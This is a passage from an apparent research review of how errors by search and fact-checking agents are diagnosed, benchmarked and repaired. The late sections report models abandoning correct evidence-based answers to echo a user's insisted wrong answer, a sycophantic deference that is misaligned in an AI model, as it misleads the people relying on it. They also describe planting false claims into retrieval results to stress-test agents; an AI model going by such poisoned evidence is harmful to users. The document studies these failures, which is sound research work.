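SearchAuditor has the model read each run in three ways. One reading follows no set procedure. Another works backwards from conditions in the question that the evidence doesn't support, and the third works forwards through the agent's decisions. A further call compares the three diagnoses with the evidence and chooses the error's step and class.

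Both the different readings and the final comparison seem to help. On a subset of 300 runs, SearchAuditor found the exact step in 49.0% of cases. Replacing the different readings with three copies of the free reading lowered this to 46.0%, and replacing the final comparison with a vote lowered it to 44.3%. The full method takes about four times as much input text as a single reading.

In the best result, both the class and the approximate step are right in fewer than four runs out of ten. Newer models may do better. Some of the apparent mistakes may be defensible, since nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with the labels.

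### Do models notice errors that researchers planted?

*Time to REFLECT* (2026) avoids uncertain labels by inserting known errors into runs and reports from research agents. A language model added one error to a single step or passage. Two annotators then checked that the error was present, that the original lacked it, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.86.

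The benchmark, REFLECT, contains 140 planted errors in reasoning, 132 in tool use and 200 in final reports. In the main test, a judge model scores the original and altered versions separately and succeeds if it gives the original the higher score. GPT-OSS-120B did best on reasoning, at 45.7%. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on tool use, at 54.5%, and on reports, at 47.5%.

A judge that gave random scores with no ties would succeed about half the time, so these results look worse than guessing. This is probably because the judges often gave both versions the same score, which counts as a failure. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning errors, which would be almost impossible if it had scored at random without ties. Most of the time, the judges probably missed the difference rather than preferring the faulty version.

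Performance also depended on the type of error. GPT-5.4's percentages for tool use correspond to 10 of 11 structural errors but only 20 of 54 groundedness errors. A fact-checking agent's verdict has to rest on its evidence, so a judge with this weakness could miss many of the most important failures.

Judges did much better when they looked at a single step or passage. GPT-5.4's success on reasoning errors rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But REFLECT inserts its errors at known locations. Someone diagnosing a real failure would have to judge every step, which takes more work and creates more chances for false alarms. Judging the whole run also worked better for some errors, such as shallow reflection, that are hard to recognise in one step.

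In this test, REFLECT only requires judges to score the faulty version lower, not to name the type of error. SearchAuditor's task is closer to classifying a fact-checker's failures, because the model is told that the run failed and has to identify where and why. REFLECT's labels are more certain, but its planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those an agent makes naturally.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

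Two annotators who share definitions should usually choose the same class. The percentage of cases on which they agree is a misleading measure, because they would agree on some cases by chance, especially if one class is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator kept the same class shares but assigned classes at random. Suppose that two annotators classify 100 failed runs as follows:

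| First annotator | Second: missing evidence | Second: misread evidence | Second: dataset fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 51 | 6 | 3 | 60 |
| Misread evidence | 6 | 18 | 1 | 25 |
| Dataset fault | 3 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 25 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 51 + 18 + 11 = 80 runs. Both use the three classes for 60%, 25% and 15% of the runs, so the expected agreement is

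$$p_e = 0.60^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.445,$$

and kappa is (0.80 − 0.445) / (1 − 0.445), or about 0.64. *Statistically Significant Results on Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025) cites 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement, and notes that many texts argue for 0.80. With only 100 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 0.50 to 0.78, so this example doesn't clearly pass even the lower standard.

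A similar percentage of agreement is much less impressive when the classes are more uneven. If both annotators put 90% of the runs in one class and 5% in each of the other two, chance agreement is 81.5%. Agreement on 85% of the runs then gives a kappa of only 0.19. This matters for fact-checking because one class can dominate, as insufficient evidence did among WKGFC's errors on AggreFact-CNN.

In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people and GPT-5.6-sol labelled 60 failed runs, deciding whether each of 17 error codes applied. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of these decisions on average, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.538. These figures imply chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most codes don't apply to most runs. The model agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, so better definitions of the codes might help more than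 a better model.

In SearchAuditor's results, GPT-5.5 classified errors with 54.8% accuracy. If it used the six classes in the same proportions as the annotators, chance agreement would be about 20% and kappa would be about 0.43.

A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right. Two annotators who both believed that every early answer shows overconfidence would agree perfectly, but both could be wrong about the cause. A rule-based program gives the same labels every time, so it is more useful to compare its classes with the causes that people identify in a sample of the same runs. Gong and colleagues' error analysis doesn't include such a comparison.

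### The first error or the last chance to recover

Annotators can agree about everything that happened in a run and still choose different errors to label. Suppose that an agent may search three times to check whether the Veldra Library (1911) is older than the Veldra Town Hall (1898):

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the library and finds its opening year |
| 2 | Searches for the town hall, finds the renovation year 1923 and records it as the opening year |
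| 3 | Spends its last search confirming the library's date |
| 4 | Answers "supported" |

The agent makes its first error at step 2, where it misreads the date. Its last chance to find the right evidence is at step 3, where a better query could have found 1898. An annotator who labels the first error would classify the failure as misread evidence, and the repair would be to check what each date refers to. If the annotator labels the last chance instead, the failure would be classified as a wasted search, and the repair would be to use the final search on the least certain fact.

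Most recent work on tracing agents' failures favours the earlier point. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause by a thought experiment that keeps the steps before a given step, replaces that step, and reruns everything after it. The root cause is the earliest step for which some replacement leads to a correct outcome. Later steps that could also be repaired count as consequences.

Taken literally, this definition can attribute the failure to a step that contained no mistake. In the example, a lucky query at step 1 could have found both opening years, but searching for the library first was reasonable. Liang and colleagues avoid this by telling annotators not to mark an exploratory query just because it was unhelpful. *DeFA* (2026) has a model compare how directly each candidate step explains the failure. In one of its examples, an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another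 agent compares two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting wrong count. DeFA selects step 16, as the human annotators did, although the chain of events starts at step 12.

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) uses both conventions. Its prompt instructs the model to prefer the earliest step at which good data becomes corrupted. If candidates are otherwise close, the model should prefer the step that first makes recovery hard or impossible.

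Rerunning a corrected trajectory may be an objective way to choose, but a fair test needs several reruns with the correction and several without it, because fact-checking agents can recover by luck. The system of Pavlíček and colleagues did so on some claims when they ran it again without changes.

The better convention depends on what the labels are for. Developers improving an agent's reading or searching need the first error, because fixing it may also remove later mistakes. Developers building a monitor that interrupts failing runs need to know how long recovery remains possible. There is often plenty of time to interrupt a run, since the agents that Liang and colleagues studied made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the critical step. An annotator who has already read the whole run could mark both points with little extra work.

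### Six tests for the published classifications

A good classification has definitions that a newcomer can apply and a class for every failure. Each error falls into only one class, or the number of errors that fall into several is reported. Independent annotators agree when they use the classification, and it still works on a new system. People can also use it to predict which repairs will help.

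This table applies some of these tests to the main classifications of fact-checking errors, with SearchAuditor's for comparison:

| Classification | Who or what assigns the class | One class per error? | What it leaves out | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WKGFC's three classes | Rules applied to the trajectory | No, and the size of the overlap is missing | Crashes and some early stops | None |
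| FIRE's nine types | People | Yes | Nothing among the 135 failures | None in the error analysis |
| R2VC's categories | People | One main category and one subtype | Errors outside the sample of 250 | None in the error analysis |
| First gap in the reference evidence (Pavlíček and colleagues) | A program | Yes | Claims without reference evidence | Not needed to apply the rule |
| Reasons for wrong abstentions (Pavlíček and colleagues) | Claude | Yes | All other errors | None |
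| SearchAuditor's six causes | People, after a model's suggestions | Yes | Runs with no answer or no single cause | None, with one annotator per run |

None of the fact-checking classifications comes with a figure for annotator agreement. This is a serious gap for the hand-made ones, because their categories require judgement. Annotators agreed only weakly on Qiu and colleagues' kinds of insufficient evidence, and the same could be true of FIRE's and R2VC's finer categories.

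SearchAuditor has the clearest definitions, because each class comes with rules that separate it from similar classes. FIRE's types cover the widest range of failures and are the only ones in the table that include faulty benchmark claims. The first-gap rule is the easiest to reproduce, but it needs complete reference evidence, which most real claims don't have.

There is little evidence on whether any of these schemes works on a new fact-checking system. A scheme fails on a new system when errors don't fit its classes or annotators can't tell the classes apart. Dixit and Pandey already expect to need more error types if they move R2VC from Wikipedia to the open web. The share of errors in each class may change even if the scheme still works. In Liang and colleagues' study, for example, search coverage gaps made up 29% to 33% of failures for the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% for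 those that searched most.

Liang and colleagues tested whether their diagnoses lead to useful repairs. They took 213 questions that the model Kimi K2.6 had answered wrongly and resumed each run from the step that SearchAuditor identified as the cause of the error, with SearchAuditor's advice added. This corrected 37 answers. Restarting from scratch corrected 20, and resuming at the same step with only a general instruction to reconsider corrected 12. The advice therefore mattered, and knowing the step was not enough. Because the advice was specific to each run, the experiment can't show whether the error class alone would have been enough to choose the right repair.

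## How the choice of benchmark changes the error counts

Most of WKGFC's wrong verdicts on FEVER were overconfidence errors, while most on the other four benchmarks were insufficient-evidence errors. Gong and colleagues used the same agent and the same three rules throughout, but the claims, the evidence available to the agent and the meaning of the labels changed between benchmarks. The counts show which kinds of claim are hard to check if the claims caused the difference in errors, but they mostly reflect the design of the test if the evidence or the labels caused it.

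### Claims written from Wikipedia

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER from sentences in the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. Annotators wrote short claims about each page's subject and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping a name. According to Jiang and colleagues, more than 87% of FEVER claims need information from only one article.

This suits WKGFC well. A typical claim names a well-known subject, so Wikidata probably has an entry with the basic facts. The initial graph will often look complete, and the agent can answer at once. Any mistake it then makes is an overconfidence error by definition.

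HOVER's annotators began with claims based on two articles and made some of them harder by replacing a name with a description from another article. One claim says that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion. In the three-article version, Carpentier becomes the Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, and in a four-article version the car also becomes the model that Trevor Bayne drives. Each replacement removes a name that WKGFC could have matched to a Wikidata entry. In the four-article version, the initial graph starts from Bayne instead of the Ford Fusion, so the agent has to find the car from there. Jiang and colleagues designed the benchmark to require this kind of search, so it is not surprising that many runs involve further retrieval.

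HOVER's labels also depend on a fixed set of sentences, because annotators had to ignore anything they knew from elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues argue that the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director" should be labelled NEI, because the supplied evidence mentions only a film by Christopher Nolan, who is English, and Bale could have made another film that year. He did make another, *The Fighter*, directed by the American David O. Russell. An agent that searched the web could correctly answer "supported", and HOVER's scoring would mark it wrong.

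### Claims that fact-checkers had already investigated

Some of the political statements in LIAR-New lack the context needed to check them. Pelrine and colleagues report that three annotators rated 927 statements as possible to check, 581 as hard and 449 as impossible. An example of an impossible statement is "The senator said the earth is flat", because no search can establish which senator it refers to. An agent that tries to check it anyway may well search the web until its budget runs out, and a wrong verdict would then fall into two error classes.

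Gong and colleagues tested 200 LIAR-New claims after removing those without verifiable evidence, but they don't say whether they used these ratings to decide which to remove. A random sample of 200 from the unfiltered dataset would contain about 46 impossible claims and 59 hard ones. WKGFC may have made only about 30 errors on this benchmark, so even a few such claims would noticeably change the error shares.

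AVeriTeC's annotators did more to prevent this. One annotator extracted a claim from a fact-checker's article and added missing context. A second wrote questions about the claim, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. A third gave a verdict from those answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded claims that still caused disagreement. Every supported or refuted claim that remained therefore had evidence from which another annotator had reached the same verdict. An agent may still fail to find that evidence, because pages disappear and the annotators had the fact-checker's article to guide them.

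### AggreFact-CNN without the article

The labels in AggreFact-CNN mark whether a summary is consistent with its news article, not whether it is true. A summary can repeat an article's mistake or add a true fact that isn't in the article. WKGFC and FIRE had to judge the summaries without the articles.

*GraphCheck* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the same benchmark with the article in its prompt and reported a balanced accuracy of 66.8%. WKGFC, which runs on the same model, scored 58.4% without the article. The summaries average about 55 words, so each contains many details that a search could fail to confirm.

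The published figures also show which mistakes WKGFC made, although this calculation is not in the paper. Of the 558 summaries, 10.2% are inconsistent with their article, which is 57, and the other 501 are consistent. If WKGFC made 300 errors, as its error shares suggest, only one split gives the reported balanced accuracy. It wrongly rejected 285 consistent summaries and accepted 15 inconsistent ones:

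$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{501-285}{501}+\frac{57-15}{57}\right) = 58.4\%.$$

In 95% of the errors, WKGFC labeled a faithful summary as refuted, most likely because it couldn't confirm the summary. A system that always answered "supported" would have made only 57 errors.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar pattern in VeriScore, a program that extracts claims from a model's text and looks for support in web search results. They compared its decisions with those of two human annotators. Where the annotators agreed with each other, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

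The near-total insufficiency on AggreFact-CNN therefore mostly reflects the mismatch between the task and the evidence. The agent's own error was to answer "refuted" when it lacked support. Gong and colleagues could measure its other weaknesses by adding the article to the initial evidence and applying the same rules again. Some errors would remain, since the best system in Chen and colleagues' comparison reached only 69.5% with the article.

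### What two labels do to the counts

Gong and colleagues reduced all five benchmarks to supported and refuted, but the refuted label covers different things in each:

| Benchmark | What counts as refuted | Share refuted | Errors per 100 claims if the agent always answers "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Refuted claims | 50.0% | 50 |
| HOVER | Refuted and NEI claims | 50.0% | 50 |
| LIAR-New | False and partly true statements | 76.0% | 24 |
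| AVeriTeC | Refuted and conflicting claims | 73.7% | 26 |
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries inconsistent with the article | 10.2% | 90 |

The last column, calculated from the published shares, shows the errors an agent makes when it finds nothing and answers "refuted". If the claims it can't settle have the same mix of labels as the rest, it makes nearly four times as many errors on AggreFact-CNN as on LIAR-New, even though its searches fail equally often. An analysis of wrong verdicts would therefore attribute far more errors to insufficient evidence on AggreFact-CNN, only because a smaller share of its claims are refuted.

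HOVER's NEI claims remain in the test because the benchmark doesn't separate them from refuted ones. Jiang and colleagues merged the two labels after a check on 100 claims, in which another annotator's label matched the majority only 63% of the time. Merging them raised the match to 90%.

The percentages for AVeriTeC's development set correspond to 122 supported, 305 refuted, 38 conflicting and 35 NEI claims. With the NEI claims removed, counting the conflicting ones as refuted gives almost exactly the share of refuted claims that Gong and colleagues report. Some of the 38 conflicting claims are technically true but misleading, and an agent that labels one of them "supported" makes an error. Given its balanced accuracy of 73.2%, WKGFC must have made between 65 and 184 errors on AVeriTeC. The conflicting claims could account for a large part of these errors or for very few.

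Gong and colleagues may have used an even stricter rule for LIAR-New, counting "mostly true" statements as refuted. Their test contains 48 supported claims, exactly the number of statements in the whole benchmark that PolitiFact rated "true".

Even if the test allowed NEI as an answer, an agent that reached its retrieval limit undecided would still have to guess, because every remaining claim is labelled supported or refuted and NEI would be marked wrong. To remove the need to guess, the test would also have to keep the NEI claims or score abstentions separately from wrong verdicts.

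Keeping the NEI claims makes a large difference to accuracy. *Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that, like WKGFC, queries a knowledge graph before the web. Its accuracy on FEVER was 93.1% without NEI claims and 70.2% with them. Part of the drop occurs because the system has no proper way of detecting that evidence is missing.

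### Are the labels right?

Some of that drop may also come from the NEI labels. Kolli and colleagues took 150 NEI claims for which their system kept finding evidence, and asked two people whether the evidence was sufficient. At least one of them accepted it for over 70% of the claims. The two people agreed on 70.7% of the claims (kappa = 0.385). Together, these figures imply that both accepted the evidence for a little under half.

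Kolli and colleagues chose claims for which their system had found something, and the system could search the web. FEVER's annotators worked with the introductions of Wikipedia pages from June 2017, so a claim they couldn't settle may have an answer further down the page or on another website. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of FEVER's NEI labels are wrong.

Labels of supported and refuted are more reliable, but even a few wrong ones can make up much of an accurate agent's error count. Thorne and colleagues checked 227 FEVER examples themselves and found four wrong labels. At that rate, about 23 of the 1,332 FEVER claims in Gong and colleagues' test would be mislabelled, and an agent that judged every claim correctly would appear to make about 23 errors. WKGFC made about 108 errors, so roughly a fifth of them could be mistakes in the benchmark. Four cases are too few for a precise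 estimate, and the 95% interval for the number of mislabelled claims is about 6 to 59. If WKGFC judged a mislabelled claim correctly from its initial graph, this would count as an overconfidence error under the rules.

The reference evidence is also incomplete. Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to find every relevant sentence for a sample of claims, and found that the ordinary annotators had recorded only 72% of those sentences. For *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a competition on the benchmark, annotators reviewed new evidence that the competing systems had found and added it to the test set.

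*Verifying the Verifiers* is a broader audit, covering 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including HOVER and AggreFact-CNN. Four language models judged each example, and people then inspected 344 cases where a model's verdict differed from the label and three automatic judges accepted the model's reasoning. The model was wrong in only 68 of these cases, while the label was wrong in 117 and the example was ambiguous in 159. One ambiguous case depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" refer to the same football club.

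Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. MiniCheck, a small specialised model, fell from second place to fifth. AggreFact-CNN changed more than most of the benchmarks. The number of summaries labelled inconsistent with their article fell from 47 to 21, and the number labelled consistent rose from 47 to 62. On HOVER, the number of "not supported" claims fell only from 150 to 133.

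If a third of the inconsistent labels in Gong and colleagues' test were also wrong, a perfect checker would score only about 83% on AggreFact-CNN. This figure is an illustration, because the audit filtered its examples and balanced their labels, so its error rates may not apply to the full benchmarks.

### When the evidence contains the answer

Another problem with claims from fact-checking sites is that a fact-checker has already published the verdict. An agent that finds the article can copy the verdict without weighing any evidence.

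In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) measured how much such conclusions help. They collected 2,982 PolitiFact articles and manually deleted the fact-checkers' analysis, including remarks such as "but this photo doesn't show it". The resulting dataset, Politi-Fact-Only, keeps the facts that were available before the fact-check. The articles became 18% shorter on average, and those about false claims lost more text (25%) than those about true ones (10%).

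Shukla and colleagues compared eight versions of fact-checking systems on the original and filtered articles. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five truth ratings, fell by 11.39 points on average. The individual results varied widely:

| System | Original articles | Filtered articles |
|---|---|---|
| HiSS, an earlier system that splits claims into parts | 60.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, asked directly | 57.2 | 31.6 |
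| RAV, their own agent, with Llama 3.1 70B | 45.0 | 41.6 |
| RAV without any evidence | 22.4 | 26.5 |

The version without evidence gained four points even though it never saw the articles that were filtered, so differences of a few points, including the small drop for RAV, may be noise. Excluding that version, the average drop is 13.6 points. Some of this drop may have occurred because the annotators deleted useful facts along with the commentary, but the losses of 26 and 38 points suggest that some systems relied heavily on the fact-checkers' conclusions.

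This could also affect WKGFC's results on LIAR-New and AVeriTeC. Gong and colleagues describe filters that select web passages for relevance and consistency with the claim, but none that removes fact-checkers' articles. If the agent found the published verdict for some claims, few of those claims would appear in the error analysis, and the errors would come disproportionately from claims whose fact-check was hard to find. Schlichtkrull and colleagues tried to prevent such leaks by restricting their annotators to pages older than the claim, but they still estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set come from fact-checking sites.

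### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To learn how different kinds of claims affect an agent's errors, a researcher should vary the claims and keep everything else the same, including the agent and its prompts. Kolli and colleagues report an F1 of 0.80 for GPT-4o-mini on FEVER's supported and refuted claims without retrieval. Gong and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 55.3% for the larger GPT-4o under similar conditions. The difference in measures is probably too small to explain that gap, so the prompts or the choice of claims must have mattered a great deal. Gong and colleagues used one set of prompts for WKGFC throughout, but they had tuned those prompts on FEVER and HOVER, which may have given it an advantage on those two.

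The evidence source can change a score more than the method being tested. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points. The training methods they compared differed by at most 7 points, excluding one whose answers were a single short sentence. AVeriTeC results are also hard to compare because the evidence varies. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy with no evidence, and InFact, a system built on the same model, at 72.4% with the benchmark's stored web pages. Always answering "refuted" would score 61.0%, which is higher than GPT-4o's score without evidence.

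Every claim should have the same retrieval budget and label scheme, with NEI allowed either everywhere or nowhere. The proportion of refuted claims should also match across benchmarks, or the researcher should report errors separately for supported and refuted claims.

The error definitions need to mean the same thing on every benchmark, and applying the same rule does not ensure this. On FEVER, a request for a web search suggests a gap in Wikidata, because Wikidata covers much of the same material as Wikipedia. On LIAR-New, the agent has to search the web for most claims, since Wikidata has little about what politicians say. Gong and colleagues' rule for insufficient evidence treats both requests alike.

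Researchers can control for much of this by using HOVER alone, because its longer claims are rewritten versions of shorter ones. They could run an agent on the two-, three- and four-article versions of the same claim, with the same budget and sources. If exhausted-budget errors increased with each added article, the extra steps would be a much more likely cause than in a comparison between HOVER and FEVER.

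## Does the largest error class show what to fix?

Gong and colleagues end their error analysis with advice: more complete knowledge graphs and better stopping strategies are "crucial" for improving WKGFC. Researchers often go from error counts to advice like this, and the argument has four steps:

1. Most of the agent's errors belong to one class.
2. The class names the cause of those errors.
3. Removing the cause would correct the errors without spoiling other verdicts.
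4. Developers should therefore work on that cause first.

Error counts can show at most that one class contains most of the errors. On HOVER they don't single out a class, because the insufficient-evidence and exhausted-budget classes differ by only about two errors and most errors belong to both. These counts give a developer no reason to choose improving the graph over changing the stopping rule.

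### The best case for the argument

Liu, Zhu and colleagues give the argument much better support. They sorted wrong answers by whether the agent had ever retrieved a document from which a reader could derive the right answer. They recommend better queries if it hadn't and better checking of the evidence if it had. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are almost equally accurate, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but seem to need different repairs. Kimi had retrieved such a document for about three-quarters of its wrong answers, and DeepSeek for at most about half.

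They also compared agents on the same question, to hold difficulty constant. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a sufficient document, those agents were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. When Liu, Zhu and colleagues gave all the relevant documents directly to GPT-4o, it answered 87.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly, while the six agents averaged 59.5%.

This is good evidence that retrieval matters, but the rise to 87.5% isn't all due to retrieval, because GPT-4o also replaced the agents' own models as the reader. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that agents with more retrieval failures also had larger possible gains in accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.95. But each agent's possible gain is the same 87.5% minus its accuracy. The correlation therefore shows only that less accurate agents fail to retrieve the evidence more often, not how many answers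 each agent would correct if it had the evidence.

### The missing denominator

On FEVER, WKGFC made about 70 errors when it answered from the initial graph and about 38 in all its other runs. Early answers look like the main problem, but that depends on how many of the 1,332 claims WKGFC decided early, which the paper does not report. The numbers of early verdicts in this table are invented:

| Claims decided at once (invented) | Early verdicts that are wrong | All other claims | Other verdicts that are wrong |
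|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 70 (6.4%) | 232 | 38 (16.4%) |
| 400 | 70 (17.5%) | 932 | 38 (4.1%) |

In the first case, early verdicts are more reliable than later ones, even though they account for most of the errors. In the second, they are more than four times as likely to be wrong. The two error rates would be equal if about 863 verdicts were early, because early verdicts would then make up 64.8% of all claims, the same as their share of errors. The share of errors that are early is therefore informative only when compared with the share of all verdicts that are early.

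Even if the error rates were known, it would be unclear whether requiring another search would help, because the rule would also apply to early verdicts that are right. Suppose another search corrects half of the 70 errors. If WKGFC decided 1,100 claims early, 1,030 of those verdicts are right, and the rule does net harm if it makes more than 3.4% of them wrong. If WKGFC decided only 400 early, 330 are right, and the threshold rises to 10.6%. Net harm is possible, since requiring a search in FIRE seems to have introduced more errors than it corrected.

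### Hard claims can cause both long searches and errors

Hard claims make an agent search longer and make a wrong verdict more likely. Errors will therefore be common among runs that exhaust their retrieval budget, even if the limit causes none of them.

Take an invented agent that checks 100 easy claims and 100 hard ones. It gets 10% of the easy claims and 50% of the hard ones wrong, whether or not it reaches its limit:

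| Claims | Runs that reach the limit | Wrong | Runs that stop earlier | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Hard | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 90 | 41 (46%) | 110 | 19 (17%) |

Raising the retrieval limit would not correct any of the exhausted-budget errors, because the limit did not cause them. These errors are still the largest class, at 41 of 60, and runs that reach the limit are wrong almost three times as often as other runs.

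Liu, Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in real agents. When agents disagreed on the same question, those that answered correctly had made 14 fewer searches on average and found 54 percentage points more of the documents that contained the answer. They suggest that failing causes long searches at least as much as long searches cause failure. Comparing agents on the same question removes differences between questions, but not all differences between agents, and a weaker agent may both search more and answer worse. To find out whether the limit matters, a researcher has to run the same agent on the same claims with different limits.

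### Finding a fault that researchers planted

An error class may be named after something that happened in the run but didn't cause the error. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested whether automatic methods can find a cause known in advance. They started with runs in which an agent had answered correctly. At one retrieval step, they removed the results, replaced them with irrelevant text, or added a false or outdated claim. The agent then continued from that step.

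In the main experiment, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 on questions that needed three retrieval steps, the agent still answered correctly in 82% to 84% of the runs with a planted fault. Since most runs with the same fault succeeded, bad evidence in a failed run is only a weak sign of what caused the failure. Some of the failures might have happened anyway, because Pothuru and colleagues did not measure how often the agent fails when it continues from the same point without the fault.

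When the agent failed, a language model read the run and the right answer, then tried to name the faulty step. It succeeded in 26% of cases when the fault was at the first step, 25% at the second and 43% at the third. Another method repaired one step at a time, left the later steps unchanged and checked whether the answer became correct. It found the fault in 51%, 25% and 48% of cases, respectively. Each step had only 21 to 43 failures, so these figures are rough.

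In one example, the agent had to name the president of a country that set up a truth commission with Indonesia. The researchers changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" in the second set of results, and the agent replied that the evidence didn't give the president's name. Two of five diagnostic methods traced the failure to the first retrieval, one to the second, one to the third, and one to the final answer.

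### Changing one thing and counting what happens

The direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it, leave everything else alone and run the agent again. These experiments would test the main explanations for a fact-checker's errors:

| Suspected cause | Experiment | Another reason a verdict might improve |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is missing | Give the judge the complete reference evidence | The annotators' text may state the conclusion outright |
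| The limit is too low | Let the runs that reached the limit continue | The model may change its verdict by chance |
| The agent stops too early | Require one more search before it answers | An extra turn may make the model reconsider, whatever it finds |
| The agent searches for too long | Forbid the next search and require a verdict | The model may be guessing |
| The judge misreads evidence | Give the same passages to another judge | The new judge may know the answer from training |

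The researcher should run each experiment on correct verdicts as well as wrong ones. A verdict that goes from wrong to right is a repair, and one that goes from right to wrong is a damage. With $R$ repairs and $D$ damages among $N$ claims, accuracy changes by

$$\frac{R-D}{N}.$$

Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a single search with an agent on 714 new claims. The agent corrected 75 wrong verdicts but got 86 wrong that the single search had got right, so overall accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Someone who tested the agent only on the single search's 316 errors would see it correct 24% of them and might call it a success.

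The counts also show how strong the evidence for a difference is. If ten verdicts change, the split has to be at least 9 to 1 to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. If thirty change, it has to be at least 21 to 9.

Even a clear repair may not be due to the change, because an agent sometimes succeeds when it simply tries again. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this with a placebo. They restore a failed run to the point just before a chosen action, replace that action, and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

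$$\text{causal repair} = \text{success with the new action} - \text{success with the original action}.$$

The agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as issuing refunds and recording damaged stock. The researchers chose 62 failures from which the agents rarely recovered. When the original action was replayed, the average success rate was 3.5%. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action for every failure. The best score was 51.3 percentage points, though the differences between the leading models could be due to chance. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, so changing a single action may not be enough to fix them.

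Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent failures without being told which runs would fail. They mixed the failed runs with 25 successful ones, so a supervisor could do damage by interrupting a run that was going well. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing known failures but the worst of five at live supervision. A developer building a monitor can't assume that a model that explains errors well will also intervene at the right times.

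A placebo is especially important if the agent repeats its later searches. Pothuru and colleagues tried a second repair method that changed one step and then let the agent redo everything after it. For a fault planted in the wording of the second set of results, this method identified the right step in only 14% of 51 failures, compared with 59% for the method that kept later steps fixed. This is probably because redoing the search from the first step also discards the fault at the second, so the answer becomes correct and the method wrongly identifies the first step as the cause.

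### An experiment on retrieving, delivering and using evidence

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly ran several of these tests on question-answering agents in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026). They used the same benchmark as Liu, Zhu and colleagues, with 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. For each model, they took a wrong answer it had given from memory and placed it in a new conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as a claim by the user. They then measured whether the model corrected it.

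An agent can fail to correct the error at several points. The search may miss the right document, or the agent may see it listed but never open it. The model may also have the decisive passage and still answer wrongly, or keep searching and never answer. Pagadala and colleagues designed separate tests for these failures.

To test how models use evidence, they removed the search tool and gave four models passages that contained the right answer. Each model answered the same questions from the same passages with and without the earlier wrong answer:

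| Model | Questions | Correct answers lost and gained, confident earlier reply | Correct answers lost and gained, insistent user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 285 | 10 lost, 10 gained | 19 lost, 9 gained |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 523 | 102 lost, 18 gained | 179 lost, 7 gained |
| Gemma 4 31B | 542 | 7 lost, 1 gained | 14 lost, 1 gained |
| gpt-oss-120b | 493 | 17 lost, 7 gained | 67 lost, 5 gained |

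Missing evidence can't explain these losses, because the passages did not change. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points after its own confident reply and by 32.9 points when the user insisted. It usually repeated the wrong answer, including in 166 of the 179 cases it lost to an insistent user. Under the same pressure, gpt-oss lost 67 answers, of which 34 became abstentions and only 19 became the user's wrong answer. Stopping a model from agreeing with the user would therefore help Nemotron much more than gpt-oss.

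The evidence still had a much larger effect than the earlier answer. After a confident wrong reply, Nemotron's accuracy was 57 points higher with passages that contained the correct answer than with passages on the same topic that lacked it. The difference was 92 to 95 points for the other three models.

Only Qwen3.5 and Nemotron completed the main search experiments. On 100 questions previously answered incorrectly, the researchers increased the number of results per search from 5 to 20. The agents found a larger share of the documents containing the answer (up 8.6 percentage points), but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0). The agents did not open the documents containing the answer more often.

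In a smaller experiment, with 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron, the researchers either listed the right page first in the agent's first search or put the decisive passage directly into its prompt. Accuracy changed by this many percentage points compared with unaided search, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Change | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| Right page listed first | +22.0 (6.0 to 38.0) | +10.0 (−4.1 to 25.0) |
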